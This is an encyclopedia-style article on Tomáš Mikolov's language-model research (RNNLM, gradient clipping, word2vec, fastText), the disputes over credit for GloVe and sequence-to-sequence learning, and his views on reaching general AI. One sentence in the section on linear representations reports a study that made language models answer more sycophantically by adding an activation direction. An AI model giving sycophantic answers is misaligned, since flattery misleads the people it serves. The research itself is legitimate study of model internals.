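# Tomáš Mikolov on language models, credit, AI progress and risk

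## Mikolov's career and the research behind his opinions

Tomáš Mikolov is a Czech computer scientist who works on language models, programs that assign probabilities to the next word or word piece in a text and can generate text by sampling from those probabilities. He built a neural language model that clearly beat the standard models of its time, then led the work on word2vec, a set of fast methods for turning words into lists of numbers. Since 2016 he has also spoken publicly about the field. He disputes who deserves credit for sequence-to-sequence learning, which means training a neural network to read one sequence, such as a French sentence, and write another, such as its English translation. He hopes complex systems will help researchers reach general AI (he also says "strong AI"), a machine able to learn and perform the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can. In complex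 systems, such as the Game of Life, applying simple rules repeatedly produces structures that nobody specified. He has also commented on regulation and on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Born in Šumperk in 1982, Mikolov studied at Brno University of Technology, where he received his doctorate in 2012. As a doctoral student he spent six months at Johns Hopkins University, several months in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montréal and three months at Microsoft Research. He then joined Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and moved to Facebook AI Research in 2014. In 2020 he returned home to lead a group at the Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics (CIIRC) in Prague. The group's publication list at CIIRC includes work on cellular automata and a 2023 paper on language modelling by David Herel and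 Mikolov. In 2025 he co-founded BottleCap AI, a Prague company that works on more efficient AI models. President Petr Pavel awarded him the Czech Medal of Merit for science and technology on 28 October 2026. Sedlák credited his work with much of AI's current development in a news item on the award, *Prezident udělil české státní vyznamenání dvěma známým ajťákům*.

### A language model with a memory

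When Mikolov began his research, the standard tool was the n-gram model, which predicts a word from counts of short word sequences. In his doctoral thesis, *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks* (2012), he showed its weakness with the sentence "the sky above our heads is blue". The last word depends on "sky", but a model that counts four-word sequences predicts it from only "our heads is". Using longer sequences helps little, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length and most never appear in any training text.

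A recurrent neural network reads a sequence step by step and carries an internal state forward, so it needs no fixed window. Mikolov's version is the RNNLM, also the name of the toolkit he released for it in 2010. The current word enters as a vector $w(t)$ as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at that word's position and 0 everywhere else. The network mixes it with the previous state $s(t-1)$ to get a new state, and converts the new state into a probability for every possible next word:

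$$s(t) = f\big(U\,w(t) + W\,s(t-1)\big), \qquad y(t) = g\big(V\,s(t)\big)$$

$U$, $W$ and $V$ are matrices of weights that training adjusts. Since $w(t)$ contains a single 1, multiplying it by $U$ selects one column. That column is the word's vector, a list of numbers that represents the word. Training gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. $W$ controls how the old state, and through it everything read so far, affects the new one. The function $f(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps each entry to a number between 0 and 1. The softmax $g$ exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. Training compares $y(t)$ with the word that came next and adjusts the weights to make that word more probable.

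The usual yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = 2^{-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})}$$

Perplexity is two raised to the average number of bits the model needs per word, and lower is better. Eight bits per word gives a perplexity of 256, the same as a random choice among 256 equally likely words.

Mikolov tested his models on the Penn Treebank, a small corpus of *Wall Street Journal* text with about 930,000 training words and a vocabulary of 10,000. He obtained it at Johns Hopkins and put it online as a benchmark. The best n-gram model reached a perplexity of 141.2, and one RNNLM reached 124.7. Averaging the predictions of 20 RNNLMs, each with different random starting weights, lowered the perplexity to 102.1, and the best mixture of many kinds of model lowered it to 78.8. In a 2023 interview published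 by TU Delft, Mikolov recalled his eventual result as "around 70", half the n-gram perplexity. The 78.8 reported in his thesis is 44% below that of the best n-gram model.

The halving of perplexity came from combining many models, and a single network improved on the n-grams by only 12%. Mikolov also warns in his thesis that percentage reductions in perplexity exaggerate improvements. Measured in bits per word, the drop from 141.2 to 78.8 is a reduction of 11.8%, though this was still more than twice the best reduction previously published on that corpus. Mikolov complains that from about 2014 researchers compared only single models and so discarded his results, although he considers dropout, the new technique of randomly switching off units during training, to be effectively an ensemble of models.

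The same equations can generate text. One draws a word at random according to $y(t)$, feeds it back in as the next input, and repeats. Mikolov says he first tried this in the summer of 2007, compared the output with text from n-gram models, and "knew immediately that this was the future". Only his own account supports the date and his claim to have been the first to see such text. But he also had doubts early on, and wrote in the introduction to his thesis that it was unrealistically hard to build a model that understands text as people do just by reading huge quantities of it, since people probably couldn't learn to understand text that way either.

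### Exploding gradients

Getting the network to train at all took a further trick. Training relies on the gradient, a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives how fast the error changes as that weight changes. In a recurrent network the error at step $t$ depends on the state many steps earlier, and the chain of dependence is a product:

$$\frac{\partial x_t}{\partial x_k} = \prod_{t \ge i > k} W^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(x_{i-1})\big)$$

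Here $x$ is the state and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the squeezing function. With a single unit and no squeezing, the product is the recurrent weight multiplied by itself. Over 50 steps, a weight of 1.1 gives a factor of about 117, and a weight of 0.9 gives about 0.005. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) worked out the general condition in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*. Without squeezing, gradients can explode only if the largest eigenvalue of $W$ (the most that the matrix stretches any vector without turning it) exceeds 1 in absolute value. With the function $f$ above, whose slope never exceeds 1/4, the eigenvalue must exceed 4 in absolute value. Meeting this condition does not guarantee an explosion, which fits with how rarely Mikolov saw gradients explode in practice.

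In the TU Delft interview, Mikolov recalled that about 90% of his models converged on the Penn Treebank but only about 10% did on larger data. He assumed there was a bug and searched for days before he isolated the moment when a few huge gradients overwrote the weights. Such gradients were rare, but they could ruin a training run. He fixed the problem by capping the values. His thesis limits each entry of the error that accumulates in the hidden units to between −15 and 15.

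Pascanu and his co-authors changed the recipe. They leave the error alone on its way back, compute the whole gradient $g$, and shrink it if its length passes a threshold:

$$\text{if } \|g\| \ge \theta: \quad g \leftarrow \frac{\theta}{\|g\|}\,g$$

For a gradient of (100, 1) and a limit of 15, cutting each entry separately gives (15, 1), which points in a noticeably different direction. Scaling the whole vector, known as norm clipping, gives roughly (15, 0.15), which is shorter but keeps the same direction, so the step still leads downhill on the current batch of examples. Pascanu and colleagues made the change to guarantee this, but they credit Mikolov's clipping as the basis of their method and report that the two variants behave similarly in practice. On predicting the next character in the Penn Treebank, norm clipping lowered the test error from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character. It does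 not help with the opposite problem, gradients that shrink to zero. On an artificial task that required remembering the order of two symbols, clipping alone failed for sequences longer than 20, and the team needed an extra penalty term to reach 200.

Researchers still work on clipping. *Gradient Clipping Beyond Vector Norms* (2026), which cites the paper, proposes a version for weights arranged as matrices. Mikolov concluded from the episode that deep learning took off because his generation of students worked out how to use the algorithms, and that computing power was secondary. He says his RNNLM code would have beaten every rival on the hardware and data of the 1990s. That is believable for a corpus as small as the Penn Treebank but less so for anything larger, since training an RNNLM on 320 million words still took about eight weeks on one processor around 2011.

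### word2vec

Word2vec removed that computation, using an idea from Mikolov's student days. His master's thesis, *Language Modeling for Speech Recognition in Czech* (Mikolov, 2007), reported a neural model trained on about 1.17 million words of spoken Czech that cut perplexity by around 20%. He did not yet know how to train a network with more than one hidden layer, so he used one small network to learn word vectors and another to predict the next word from them. At Google he found colleagues training entire language models just to get the word vectors. He estimated that 99.9% of the training time went into parameters irrelevant to the vectors.

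Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, made the waste explicit by counting how many parameters the computer must touch per training example. For an ordinary neural language model with a fixed window the count is

$$Q = N D + N D H + H V$$

with $N$ preceding words, $D$ numbers per word vector, $H$ hidden units and $V$ words in the vocabulary. Arranging the vocabulary as a binary tree reduces $V$ to about $\log_2 V$, after which the middle term dominates. For $N = 10$, $D = 100$, $H = 500$ and a million-word vocabulary, it comes to 500,000, against about 10,000 for the output. word2vec deletes the hidden layer and the middle term goes with it. Its skip-gram variant, which takes one word and predicts the words around it, costs $C(D + D\log_2 V)$ for a window of $C$ words. With $C = 10$ that is about 21,000, some 24 times less.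 The other variant, called continuous bag-of-words or CBOW, averages the vectors of the surrounding words and predicts the one in the middle, for about 3,000.

Later that year Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced the tree with something simpler still, negative sampling. Each word gets two vectors, $v$ for when it is the input and $v'$ for when it is the word to predict. For an input word $w_I$ and a word $w_O$ found near it, training maximises

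$$\log \sigma\big({v'_{w_O}}^{\top} v_{w_I}\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}_{w_i \sim P_n(w)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(-{v'_{w_i}}^{\top} v_{w_I}\big)\Big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function as $f$. The first term rewards a large product between the vectors of words that really occurred together. The sum rewards a small product with $k$ random words drawn from a noise distribution $P_n$, in which each word's frequency counts to the power 3/4. Between 5 and 20 random words suit small data sets, and 2 to 5 are enough for large ones. So the computer updates a handful of vectors per example in place of a million. The team also threw away most occurrences of very common words. By their formula, a word that makes up 5% of the text loses about 98.6% of its occurrences at the usual setting.

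Mikolov and his colleagues wrote 19,544 analogy questions, such as "France is to Paris as Germany is to what?", to score the vectors, and counted only exact matches as correct.

| Model and vector length | Training words | Training time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNNLM, 640 | 320 million | about 8 weeks, one processor | 24.6% |
| Fixed-window language model, 100 | 6 billion | 14 days, about 180 cores | 50.8% |
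| CBOW, 300 | 783 million | 1 day, one processor | 36.1% |
| Skip-gram, 300 | 783 million | 3 days, one processor | 53.3% |
| Skip-gram, 1,000 | 6 billion | 2.5 days, about 125 cores | 65.6% |
| Skip-gram, negative sampling ($k=5$), common words thinned out, 300 | 1 billion | 14 minutes | 60% |

The last row comes from the second paper, and its speed is probably due partly to rewritten, multi-threaded code. The rows also differ in training text. With identical data and vectors of equal length, the RNNLM answered 9% of the semantic questions and 36% of the grammatical ones, against 55% and 59% for skip-gram, so the gain did not come only from more training text.

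The trade-off is that word2vec is no longer a language model. Negative sampling does not train it to produce probabilities that add up to 1, and it ignores word order inside the window. Mikolov and colleagues tested skip-gram on choosing the missing word in a sentence. It got 48.0% right, compared with 55.4% for the RNNLMs, and combining them gave 58.9%, a record at the time. The method spread widely, but only after a conference had rejected the first paper and Google had held back the code until August 2013.

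### Vector arithmetic and gender bias

word2vec owes much of its fame to a party trick that is older than word2vec. At Microsoft, Mikolov asked his supervisor Geoffrey Zweig what one would get by subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman". Zweig thought the idea silly, and Mikolov took him to a screen that showed "queen". Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Zweig published the finding in 2013 as *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, with vectors from an RNNLM.

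An invented example with two coordinates, one for royalty and one for femaleness, shows the mechanics. (Real vectors have hundreds of coordinates, and none carries a label.) Let man = (1, 1), woman = (1, 2), king = (5, 1), queen = (5, 4) and throne = (5, 0). Then

$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} = (5,1) - (1,1) + (1,2) = (5,2)$$

The program now looks for the word whose vector points most nearly the same way, measured by the cosine of the angle, where 1 means the same direction. The scores are 0.983 for king, 0.957 for queen, 0.928 for throne, 0.919 for man and 0.747 for woman. The nearest word is "king", and the program returns "queen" only because the procedure excludes the three input words. These numbers were chosen to make an input word come out nearest, but this is a common result. Both word2vec papers state the exclusion rule, and Mikolov told his TU Delft interviewer that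 without it "you would often end where you started".

"Queen" still has to rank above every other word in the vocabulary, so the analogy does show that the difference between the words for men and women points in roughly the right direction. It doesn't show that the difference leads exactly to "queen", as the equation alone suggests. Given copper and Cu as an example, the vectors correctly produced Zn for zinc but wrongly produced plutonium for uranium.

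The same rule matters more when an analogy is used as evidence of prejudice. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) searched word2vec vectors trained on Google News for pairs of words that differ in the same direction as "she" and "he". Ten crowd workers rated each of 150 pairs, and for 29 of the pairs at least half of them saw a gender stereotype. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) replied in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that if a program must answer "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" and may not say "doctor", it has to name another word, which is likely to look prejudiced. When they removed the restriction, the answer was "doctor". The 2016 search used a different formula, but it also could not return a pair such as "programmer, programmer", because the difference between two identical vectors is zero and has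 no direction.

Nissim and her co-authors are right that the analogies are poor evidence. The title of the paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues doesn't show that the vectors rank homemaker above programmer as the female counterpart of a male programmer. But Nissim and her co-authors did not argue that the vectors are free of bias, and there is better evidence for bias that doesn't use analogies. Bolukbasi and colleagues also measured how far the names of occupations lean towards "she" or "he". "Nurse" and "receptionist" were near the "she" end, and "philosopher" and "captain" were near the "he" end. Unlike the analogy test, this measurement doesn't exclude any answers. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, compared similarities in a related type of word vector and found that an occupation's lean closely followed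 the actual share of women in it. So the vectors do contain gender associations from the text, including both stereotypes and actual employment patterns.

### What lasted

word2vec gives every word one vector and has nothing for a word it has not met, a serious gap in a language like Czech, where a noun takes many endings. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues had already tried smaller units in 2012, in *Subword Language Modeling with Neural Networks*, keeping frequent words whole and splitting the others. At Facebook he returned to the problem with fastText, a library released in 2016. Bojanowski, Grave, Joulin and Mikolov (2017), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, built a word's vector as the sum of vectors for its overlapping character sequences. For "where", with sequences of three, these are "<wh", "whe", "her", "ere" and "re>", the brackets marking the ends of the word.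 An unseen word gets a usable vector from its parts.

Most language models today split text differently. Their tokenizers, the programs that do the splitting, commonly start from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbouring pair. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) brought this method to machine translation. The resulting pieces do not overlap, and the model reads each as a separate item. This is closer to the approach in the 2012 paper than to fastText, but the resemblance does not show that the method came from that paper.

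The idea of adding word vectors has held up better than the vectors themselves. Mikolov and colleagues offered an explanation for why the addition works. Under the softmax, a context word's score is the exponential of a product of vectors, so adding two word vectors multiplies their scores, and only context words that suit both score high. The sum of "Czech" and "currency" is nearest to "koruna", but the sum of "Russian" and "river" is nearest to "Moscow", with "Volga River" second. They also noticed that the vectors of recurrent networks, which are highly non-linear, got better at analogies with more training data, and suggested that the word vectors of non-linear models also tend toward a linear structure.

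Researchers now call the general form of that suggestion the linear representation hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a neural network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity, and moving along that direction strengthens or weakens the concept. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) took language models' average internal activity when they answered sycophantically and subtracted the average when they did not. Adding the difference back while the models wrote made their answers more sycophantic. This is the subtraction Mikolov showed Zweig, applied to whole answers instead of single words. The hypothesis does not cover everything inside language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles, which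 no single direction can capture.

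## Who deserves credit for word2vec and sequence-to-sequence learning

In December 2023 the NeurIPS conference (called NIPS until 2018) gave its Test of Time award to the second word2vec paper, by Mikolov and four co-authors, including Ilya Sutskever. The award is for papers that have proved important over a decade. On 13 December Mikolov published a long Facebook post about it, which became bitter after a cheerful start. He described the rejection of the first word2vec paper and Google's delay in releasing the code, and accused Stanford's GloVe project of copying tricks from word2vec. His most serious charge was that Sutskever and Quoc Le, two former colleagues at Google Brain, had published his idea for machine translation under the name "sequence to sequence" without crediting him.

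### The rejection at ICLR

In mid-December 2012, Yoshua Bengio, who was helping to start a new conference called ICLR, asked Mikolov for a paper on word analogies by early January. Mikolov told TU Delft that he wrote it over the Christmas holidays and did not write it very well, because he cared more about the code and the results. One reviewer objected that the model ignored word order. This was true, but word order matters less for word vectors than for a language model. Another reviewer, Mikolov says, pressed him to say more about papers he already cited, which had appeared after his own early work.

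Mikolov puts the acceptance rate at around 70%, which would make the rejection unusual. But Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2013 Venue Overview* lists 67 submissions, of which 23 (34%) got into the main conference, 32 went to the workshop and 12 got into neither. Mikolov and his colleagues presented their paper as a workshop poster, so it was among the nearly half of submissions that went to the workshop. Mikolov doesn't count a workshop as a publication, and the main conference did reject the paper, along with about two thirds of the other submissions.

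The reviewers who accepted the second paper to NIPS later that year did not foresee its success either. One found the improvements by Mikolov and colleagues "somewhat ad-hoc", and another would not call them "significantly original". By the time of the award, the paper had more than 40,000 citations, according to CIIRC.

Mikolov concludes that reviewers are bad at predicting which papers will matter. A 2014 experiment at NIPS is better evidence for this than his own case. The organisers had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the experiment, revisited it in 2021 and found that reviewers' scores correlated with later citations for the rejected papers but not for the accepted ones. Reviewers could therefore recognise poor papers but could not tell which good ones would be influential.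 Mikolov describes the experiment in much the same way.

He also thinks reviewers mistake complexity for effort. If two papers share an idea and one adds a dozen needless adjustments, he says, a poor reviewer will prefer the complicated one. He would like conferences to keep a database of reviewers and rate them by how well they predict which papers succeed. But if success means citations, reviewers would score well for backing whatever is already fashionable, and Mikolov complains about fashion in the same interview.

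### Releasing the code

The first word2vec paper went online in January 2013 and, as Mikolov remembers it, hardly anyone noticed it for six months. He blames the missing code. Google at first regarded the code as a competitive advantage, and senior people around him told him to stop asking. He got his approval around August 2013 through people higher up in Google Brain. In the post he credits two of his co-authors, Greg Corrado and Jeff Dean. While he waited he kept making the program shorter and faster, which is why it is so hard to read. (Some users suspected that he had made it unreadable on purpose.)

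Google applied for a patent on the method in January 2013, so it clearly saw commercial value in it. Mikolov's account is the only source for the arguments over the code, which took place inside the company.

Mikolov's case for releasing code comes from his years as a student. Around 2010, he says, researchers could publish a language model tested on private data without providing a program that anyone else could run. He asked several researchers for their data and got none. Some people compared their models with weak rivals or adjusted their settings on the test data, which made their results look better than they should have. When he published his own results, the improvements were so large that few believed them. Because the RNNLM code was public, sceptics could look for a mistake, and some wrote to him wrongly believing they had found one.

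The release of word2vec had the same effect on a larger scale. Within a year, RARE Technologies, which had no part in the original work, was testing word2vec against GloVe and other newer methods.

Mikolov concedes that open code, combined with the pressure to publish, encourages small changes to existing models. A student who starts from scratch has to compete with models that many people have improved over years. It is easier to download one of those models, change a detail without fully understanding the rest, and publish a slightly better score. Mikolov still wants researchers to release their code, but as a remedy he proposes benchmark tracks in which every program must train within a fixed number of hours on a standard machine. He admits this would not make the contest equal, since a rich laboratory could try thousands of settings beforehand and submit only the best.

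### GloVe

Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning published GloVe, short for Global Vectors, at Stanford in 2014. Where word2vec goes through a text one example at a time, GloVe first counts how often each pair of words occurs close together. It then works from the table of counts, as Sebastian Ruder explains in *On word embeddings*. Training minimises

$$J = \sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\,\big(w_i^{\top}\tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j - \log X_{ij}\big)^2$$

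where $X_{ij}$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs near word $i$, $w_i$ and $\tilde{w}_j$ are the two words' vectors, and $b_i$ and $\tilde{b}_j$ are adjustments for how common each word is. The product of two vectors should therefore come close to the logarithm of a count. The weight $f$ makes rare pairs matter less. It rises with the count to the power 3/4, the same power as in word2vec's negative sampling. The Stanford team pointed out the resemblance themselves and cited Mikolov for it.

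In the post, Mikolov called GloVe a step back. He wrote that it was slower, needed more memory and produced worse vectors, and that it became popular because Stanford offered vectors trained on far more text. An independent 2015 comparison by Omer Levy, Yoav Goldberg and Ido Dagan supports his complaint about quality. They trained GloVe and skip-gram with negative sampling on the same Wikipedia text, and skip-gram did better on every task. They also found that settings often mattered more than the choice of method.

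Mikolov's own evidence is weaker. He wrote that his team had settled the matter in the fastText project. In *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017), Mikolov, Grave and Bojanowski released vectors that beat the best available ones by a large margin on several tasks. But they attributed the gain to combining known tricks rarely used together, so the result doesn't show which of the two basic methods is better.

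The complaint about unequal data is also awkward for him because two of the NIPS reviewers in 2013 criticised the word2vec paper for the same thing. It compared its vectors with older ones trained on as little as a thirtieth of the text. Mikolov and colleagues answered that someone who simply wants the best vectors should choose the method fast enough to train on more data. Stanford could have defended its downloads similarly, since most users wanted good vectors regardless of why they were good.

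Socher replied to the charge of copying on 16 December 2023. He congratulated Mikolov and said the award was well deserved, but he found the charge hard to understand because the GloVe paper cites Mikolov seven times. He also defended working from counts as a clever idea in its own right that made the method easier to scale. He argued that similar ideas tend to occur to several people once a topic has excited them. He recalled that as a student he had worked out a network that combines word vectors pair by pair along the structure of a sentence, and had named it a "recursive neural network". A few days later he searched for the name and found that other researchers had had the same idea in the 1980s.

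The shared 3/4 power suggests that GloVe borrowed something from word2vec, but its seven citations show that any borrowing was open. Researchers often build on each other's published tricks, and citing them is the normal way to give credit. Mikolov's remaining complaint is that GloVe got more attention than its results deserved, and the evidence from Levy and his co-authors gives that complaint some support.

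### Paragraph vectors

Mikolov's disagreement with Le over paragraph vectors was already in print by the end of 2014. The two had published the method together earlier that year. It extends word2vec by giving each paragraph or document its own vector, which training adjusts to help predict the words inside. They reported that a program using these vectors could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones about 92.6% of the time on a standard dataset.

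In December Mikolov published a paper with Grégoire Mesnil, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Bengio in which the same method reached just under 89%. A footnote says that, following a suggestion from Le, they could get 92.6%, but only if they left the training and test reviews unshuffled, so they considered that result invalid. The collection stores favourable and unfavourable reviews separately, so the order of the files can reveal which are which. Mikolov was thus rejecting the main figure from a paper that listed him as an author. The footnote concerns one experiment and doesn't show who invented the method, but anyone can read it and repeat the test.

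### Translating words with a matrix

When a NIPS reviewer asked whether word vectors were useful for any real task, Mikolov and his co-authors pointed to *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, a new paper by Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013). The three had noticed that words for numbers and animals form similar patterns in the English and Spanish vector spaces, even though they had trained each space separately. If one space is roughly a rotated and stretched copy of the other, a single matrix should map words between the two languages.

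To find the matrix they took the 5,000 most common words in one language and had Google Translate supply the translations. Let $x_i$ be the vector of an English word and $z_i$ the vector of its Spanish translation. The matrix $W$ is the one that minimises the sum of squared errors:

$$\min_W \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert W x_i - z_i \rVert^2$$

To translate a new word, the program multiplies its vector by $W$ and picks the Spanish word whose vector is closest in direction to the result. The team tested this on the next 1,000 most common words. From English to Spanish, the first choice was right 33% of the time, and the right word was among the first five choices 51% of the time. For English to Czech, the figures were 27% and 47%. A simple comparison of spelling was right 13% and 24% of the time for Spanish. The paper is better known for a figure of almost 90%, but that is for the first five choices,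 in a test that used much more training text and left out words for which the program found no close match.

This is a way to fill gaps in a dictionary. It handles one word at a time, so it can't reorder words or choose a meaning from the context. Wikipedia's *Seq2seq* gives the example "the zone of international control", which in French is "la zone de contrôle international". The adjective has to go after the noun, and a matrix that maps single words can't move it there.

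### Sequence-to-sequence learning

Mikolov says he planned to translate whole sentences with a neural language model before he joined Google in 2012. He would train the model on French sentences, each followed by its English translation, then give it a new French sentence and let it generate what came next. According to the post, this worked very well on short sentences but less well on long ones. He discussed the plan many times at Google Brain, mainly with Le and Sutskever, and they took over the project when he left for Facebook in 2014.

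The paper at issue appeared that September. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used two recurrent networks of a type called LSTM, which has gates that help it keep information over many steps. One network reads the source sentence and compresses it into a vector $v$. The other writes the translation word by word, starting from $v$:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(y_t \mid v,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

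This is close to what Mikolov describes. A language model trained on joined pairs learns to predict the French words and then the English words given the French:

$$\log P(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Sutskever and his co-authors maximised only the second sum and gave each language its own network. Mikolov's RNNLM toolkit could already train on text and generate more of it, so his story is technically plausible. Today's chatbots are closer to his version in one respect, since a single network reads the request and continues the text.

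The difference lies in what made the method work on long sentences. Sutskever and colleagues used four layers of LSTM units and fed in the source sentence backwards. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning* they list the reversal among the key technical contributions. If both sentences have 20 words in roughly the same order, each source word is 20 steps from its translation. After the reversal the average distance is still 20, but the first words are only one step apart, which makes it easier for training to start connecting the two sentences. The reversal raised one model's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 25.9 to 30.6. Five models together scored 34.8, compared with 33.3 for a conventional phrase-based system. The team reported no difficulty with long sentences, so if Mikolov's recollection is right, they solved the problem that had stopped him.

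He complained in the post that they had thanked nearly everyone in Google Brain except him. In the acknowledgements they thank eleven people by name, not including Mikolov, and then the Google Brain team as a whole. They do cite the RNNLM and his doctoral thesis in the section on related work, and they take the clipping of large gradients partly from his paper with Pascanu and Bengio. The dispute is therefore about what he told them in conversation, not his published work.

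Le answered on X a few days after the post. He congratulated Mikolov on the award but called his account inaccurate. Le said he and his co-authors remembered that Mikolov had never suggested the idea to them and had been highly sceptical when they described it to him. Sutskever and Vinyals do not appear to have replied separately.

The two accounts contradict each other, and the published documents don't show which is correct. Mikolov's slides from December 2013, *Learning Representations of Text using Neural Networks* (Mikolov, 2013), present joint work with Sutskever, Le and others that included translating words and phrases. The three were working on translation together less than a year before the disputed paper, so it would be strange if they had never discussed translating whole sentences, but the outline of the talk doesn't mention it. Old emails or code at Google might settle the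 matter, but nobody has published any.

Other researchers published before either side. In October 2013 Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom at Oxford published a model that turned a whole source sentence into a vector and generated the translation from it with a recurrent network. They used it mostly to rank translations that another system had produced. In June 2014 Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues, including Bengio, described a pair of recurrent networks that encode a phrase and decode it into another language. They too used theirs to improve a conventional system. One of Cho's co-authors was Holger Schwenk, whom Mikolov names as one of his main influences. Sutskever and his co-authors cite both papers and credit Kalchbrenner and Blunsom as the first to map an entire sentence to a vector. The advance Sutskever's team made was to translate directly with the network and beat a phrase-based system.

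Wikipedia's editors nonetheless name Le as the original developer of the approach, and NeurIPS (2024) gave the sequence-to-sequence paper a Test of Time award a year after word2vec's. If Mikolov's memory is accurate, his former colleagues owed him at least an acknowledgment and perhaps an offer of co-authorship. He would still not be the sole inventor, because Kalchbrenner and Blunsom had published their model while he was at Google.

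## The limits of language models and the routes he proposes to general AI

Mikolov already doubted in his thesis that a model could understand text just by reading it. His later remarks are mostly about the direction of the whole field. In 2018 he told the Czech internet television channel DVTV that researchers were still far from AI and were perhaps doing it all wrong. According to Tyl's summary in *Czech AI Celebrity Tomáš Mikolov on DV TV!* (2018), he defined AI as a computer that can communicate like a human. He did not believe that small, steady improvements would produce this, and was waiting for a breakthrough idea quite different from current research.

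In 2023 Mikolov told TU Delft that the methods everyone was building on "might be wrong". He suspected that solving AI would require an understanding of emergence, the appearance of structure that nobody specified. He did not say that language models would stop improving or could never lead to general AI. His company, BottleCap AI, was blunter when it announced a $7.5 million funding round, writing that adding computing power works "until it doesn't", after which costs explode and "true reasoning barely improves". The announcement was unsigned, so it is weak evidence of Mikolov's own view.

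The 2018 definition has aged badly. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat by text for five minutes with a person and a program at once, then say which was the person. The judges picked GPT-4.5, instructed to play a character, 73% of the time. Five minutes of chat is a weak test of communicating like a human, but no program was close to passing it in 2018. The Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, was more than a year old when Mikolov spoke to DVTV. It calculates each word's representation directly from all the words before it, instead of carrying a state forward step by step. Researchers developed it into GPT-4.5 largely by enlarging and refining it, which is closer to the gradual work he distrusted than to the breakthrough he was waiting for.

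### Crowding around one design

Mikolov thinks a field can get stuck making small changes to existing models. A new idea that hasn't been tuned does worse than those models on benchmarks, so reviewers reject it and nobody does the work that might have made it outperform them. He told TU Delft that this locks researchers in a "local optimum", a point from which every small change makes things worse even though something much better may exist elsewhere.

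His own career is a fair example. The first recurrent model he built, in 2006, beat n-gram models but lost to a simpler neural network with a fixed window, and he needed years to learn how to train it properly. Meanwhile, a linguist at his university said his results must be fake and nearly got him expelled from the doctoral programme.

He also blames prominent scientists with strong opinions on social media, whose junior followers make the field look like "some sort of a cult". His example of hype is generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. They were fashionable in image generation for years, until researchers switched to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, because the results were better. The LSTM was similarly established in language, but the Transformer replaced it within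 a few years. Even the recurrent state has come back, in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models (2025), which are built partly from layers that carry a fixed-size state forward. So crowding may delay a good idea, as it did with his, but the field has changed designs several times when a rival clearly worked better. This puts ideas that need ten years before they work at all at a disadvantage, and Mikolov's hopes for general AI rest on such ideas.

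### Teaching a machine through language

His most detailed plan is *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015), which he wrote at Facebook with Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni. They wanted to begin with a learner that knows almost nothing and first teach it how to communicate and how to learn. The learner receives a stream of symbols, sends symbols back and sometimes gets a reward. A scripted teacher sets the tasks, and a simple text-based world responds to the learner's commands. Later tasks reuse the skills from earlier ones, so a good learner should need fewer and fewer examples. Eventually people take over from the scripted teacher.

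In *Tomáš Mikolov on word2vec and AI research at Microsoft, Google, Facebook*, Řehůřek lists the 2017 paper *CommAI* as a shorter version of the plan. The paper, by Baroni, Mikolov and their co-authors, proposes a platform for testing such learners. In its simplest tasks, the learner is given a description of a pattern and a string of letters, and must say whether the string fits.

In a made-up task of this style, the description might be "AB or CF", meaning any chain of those two blocks. The string ABCFAB splits into AB, CF and AB, so answering "true" earns a reward. ABCAFB starts with AB but continues with CA, so the right answer is "false". At first the learner doesn't know what "or" means, or even that it is supposed to answer, and has to work both out from the rewards. If half the strings fit, guessing succeeds half the time. The more interesting test is to change the description to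 "DG or HK". A learner that has only memorised strings has to start over, but one that has grasped "or" should be right almost at once.

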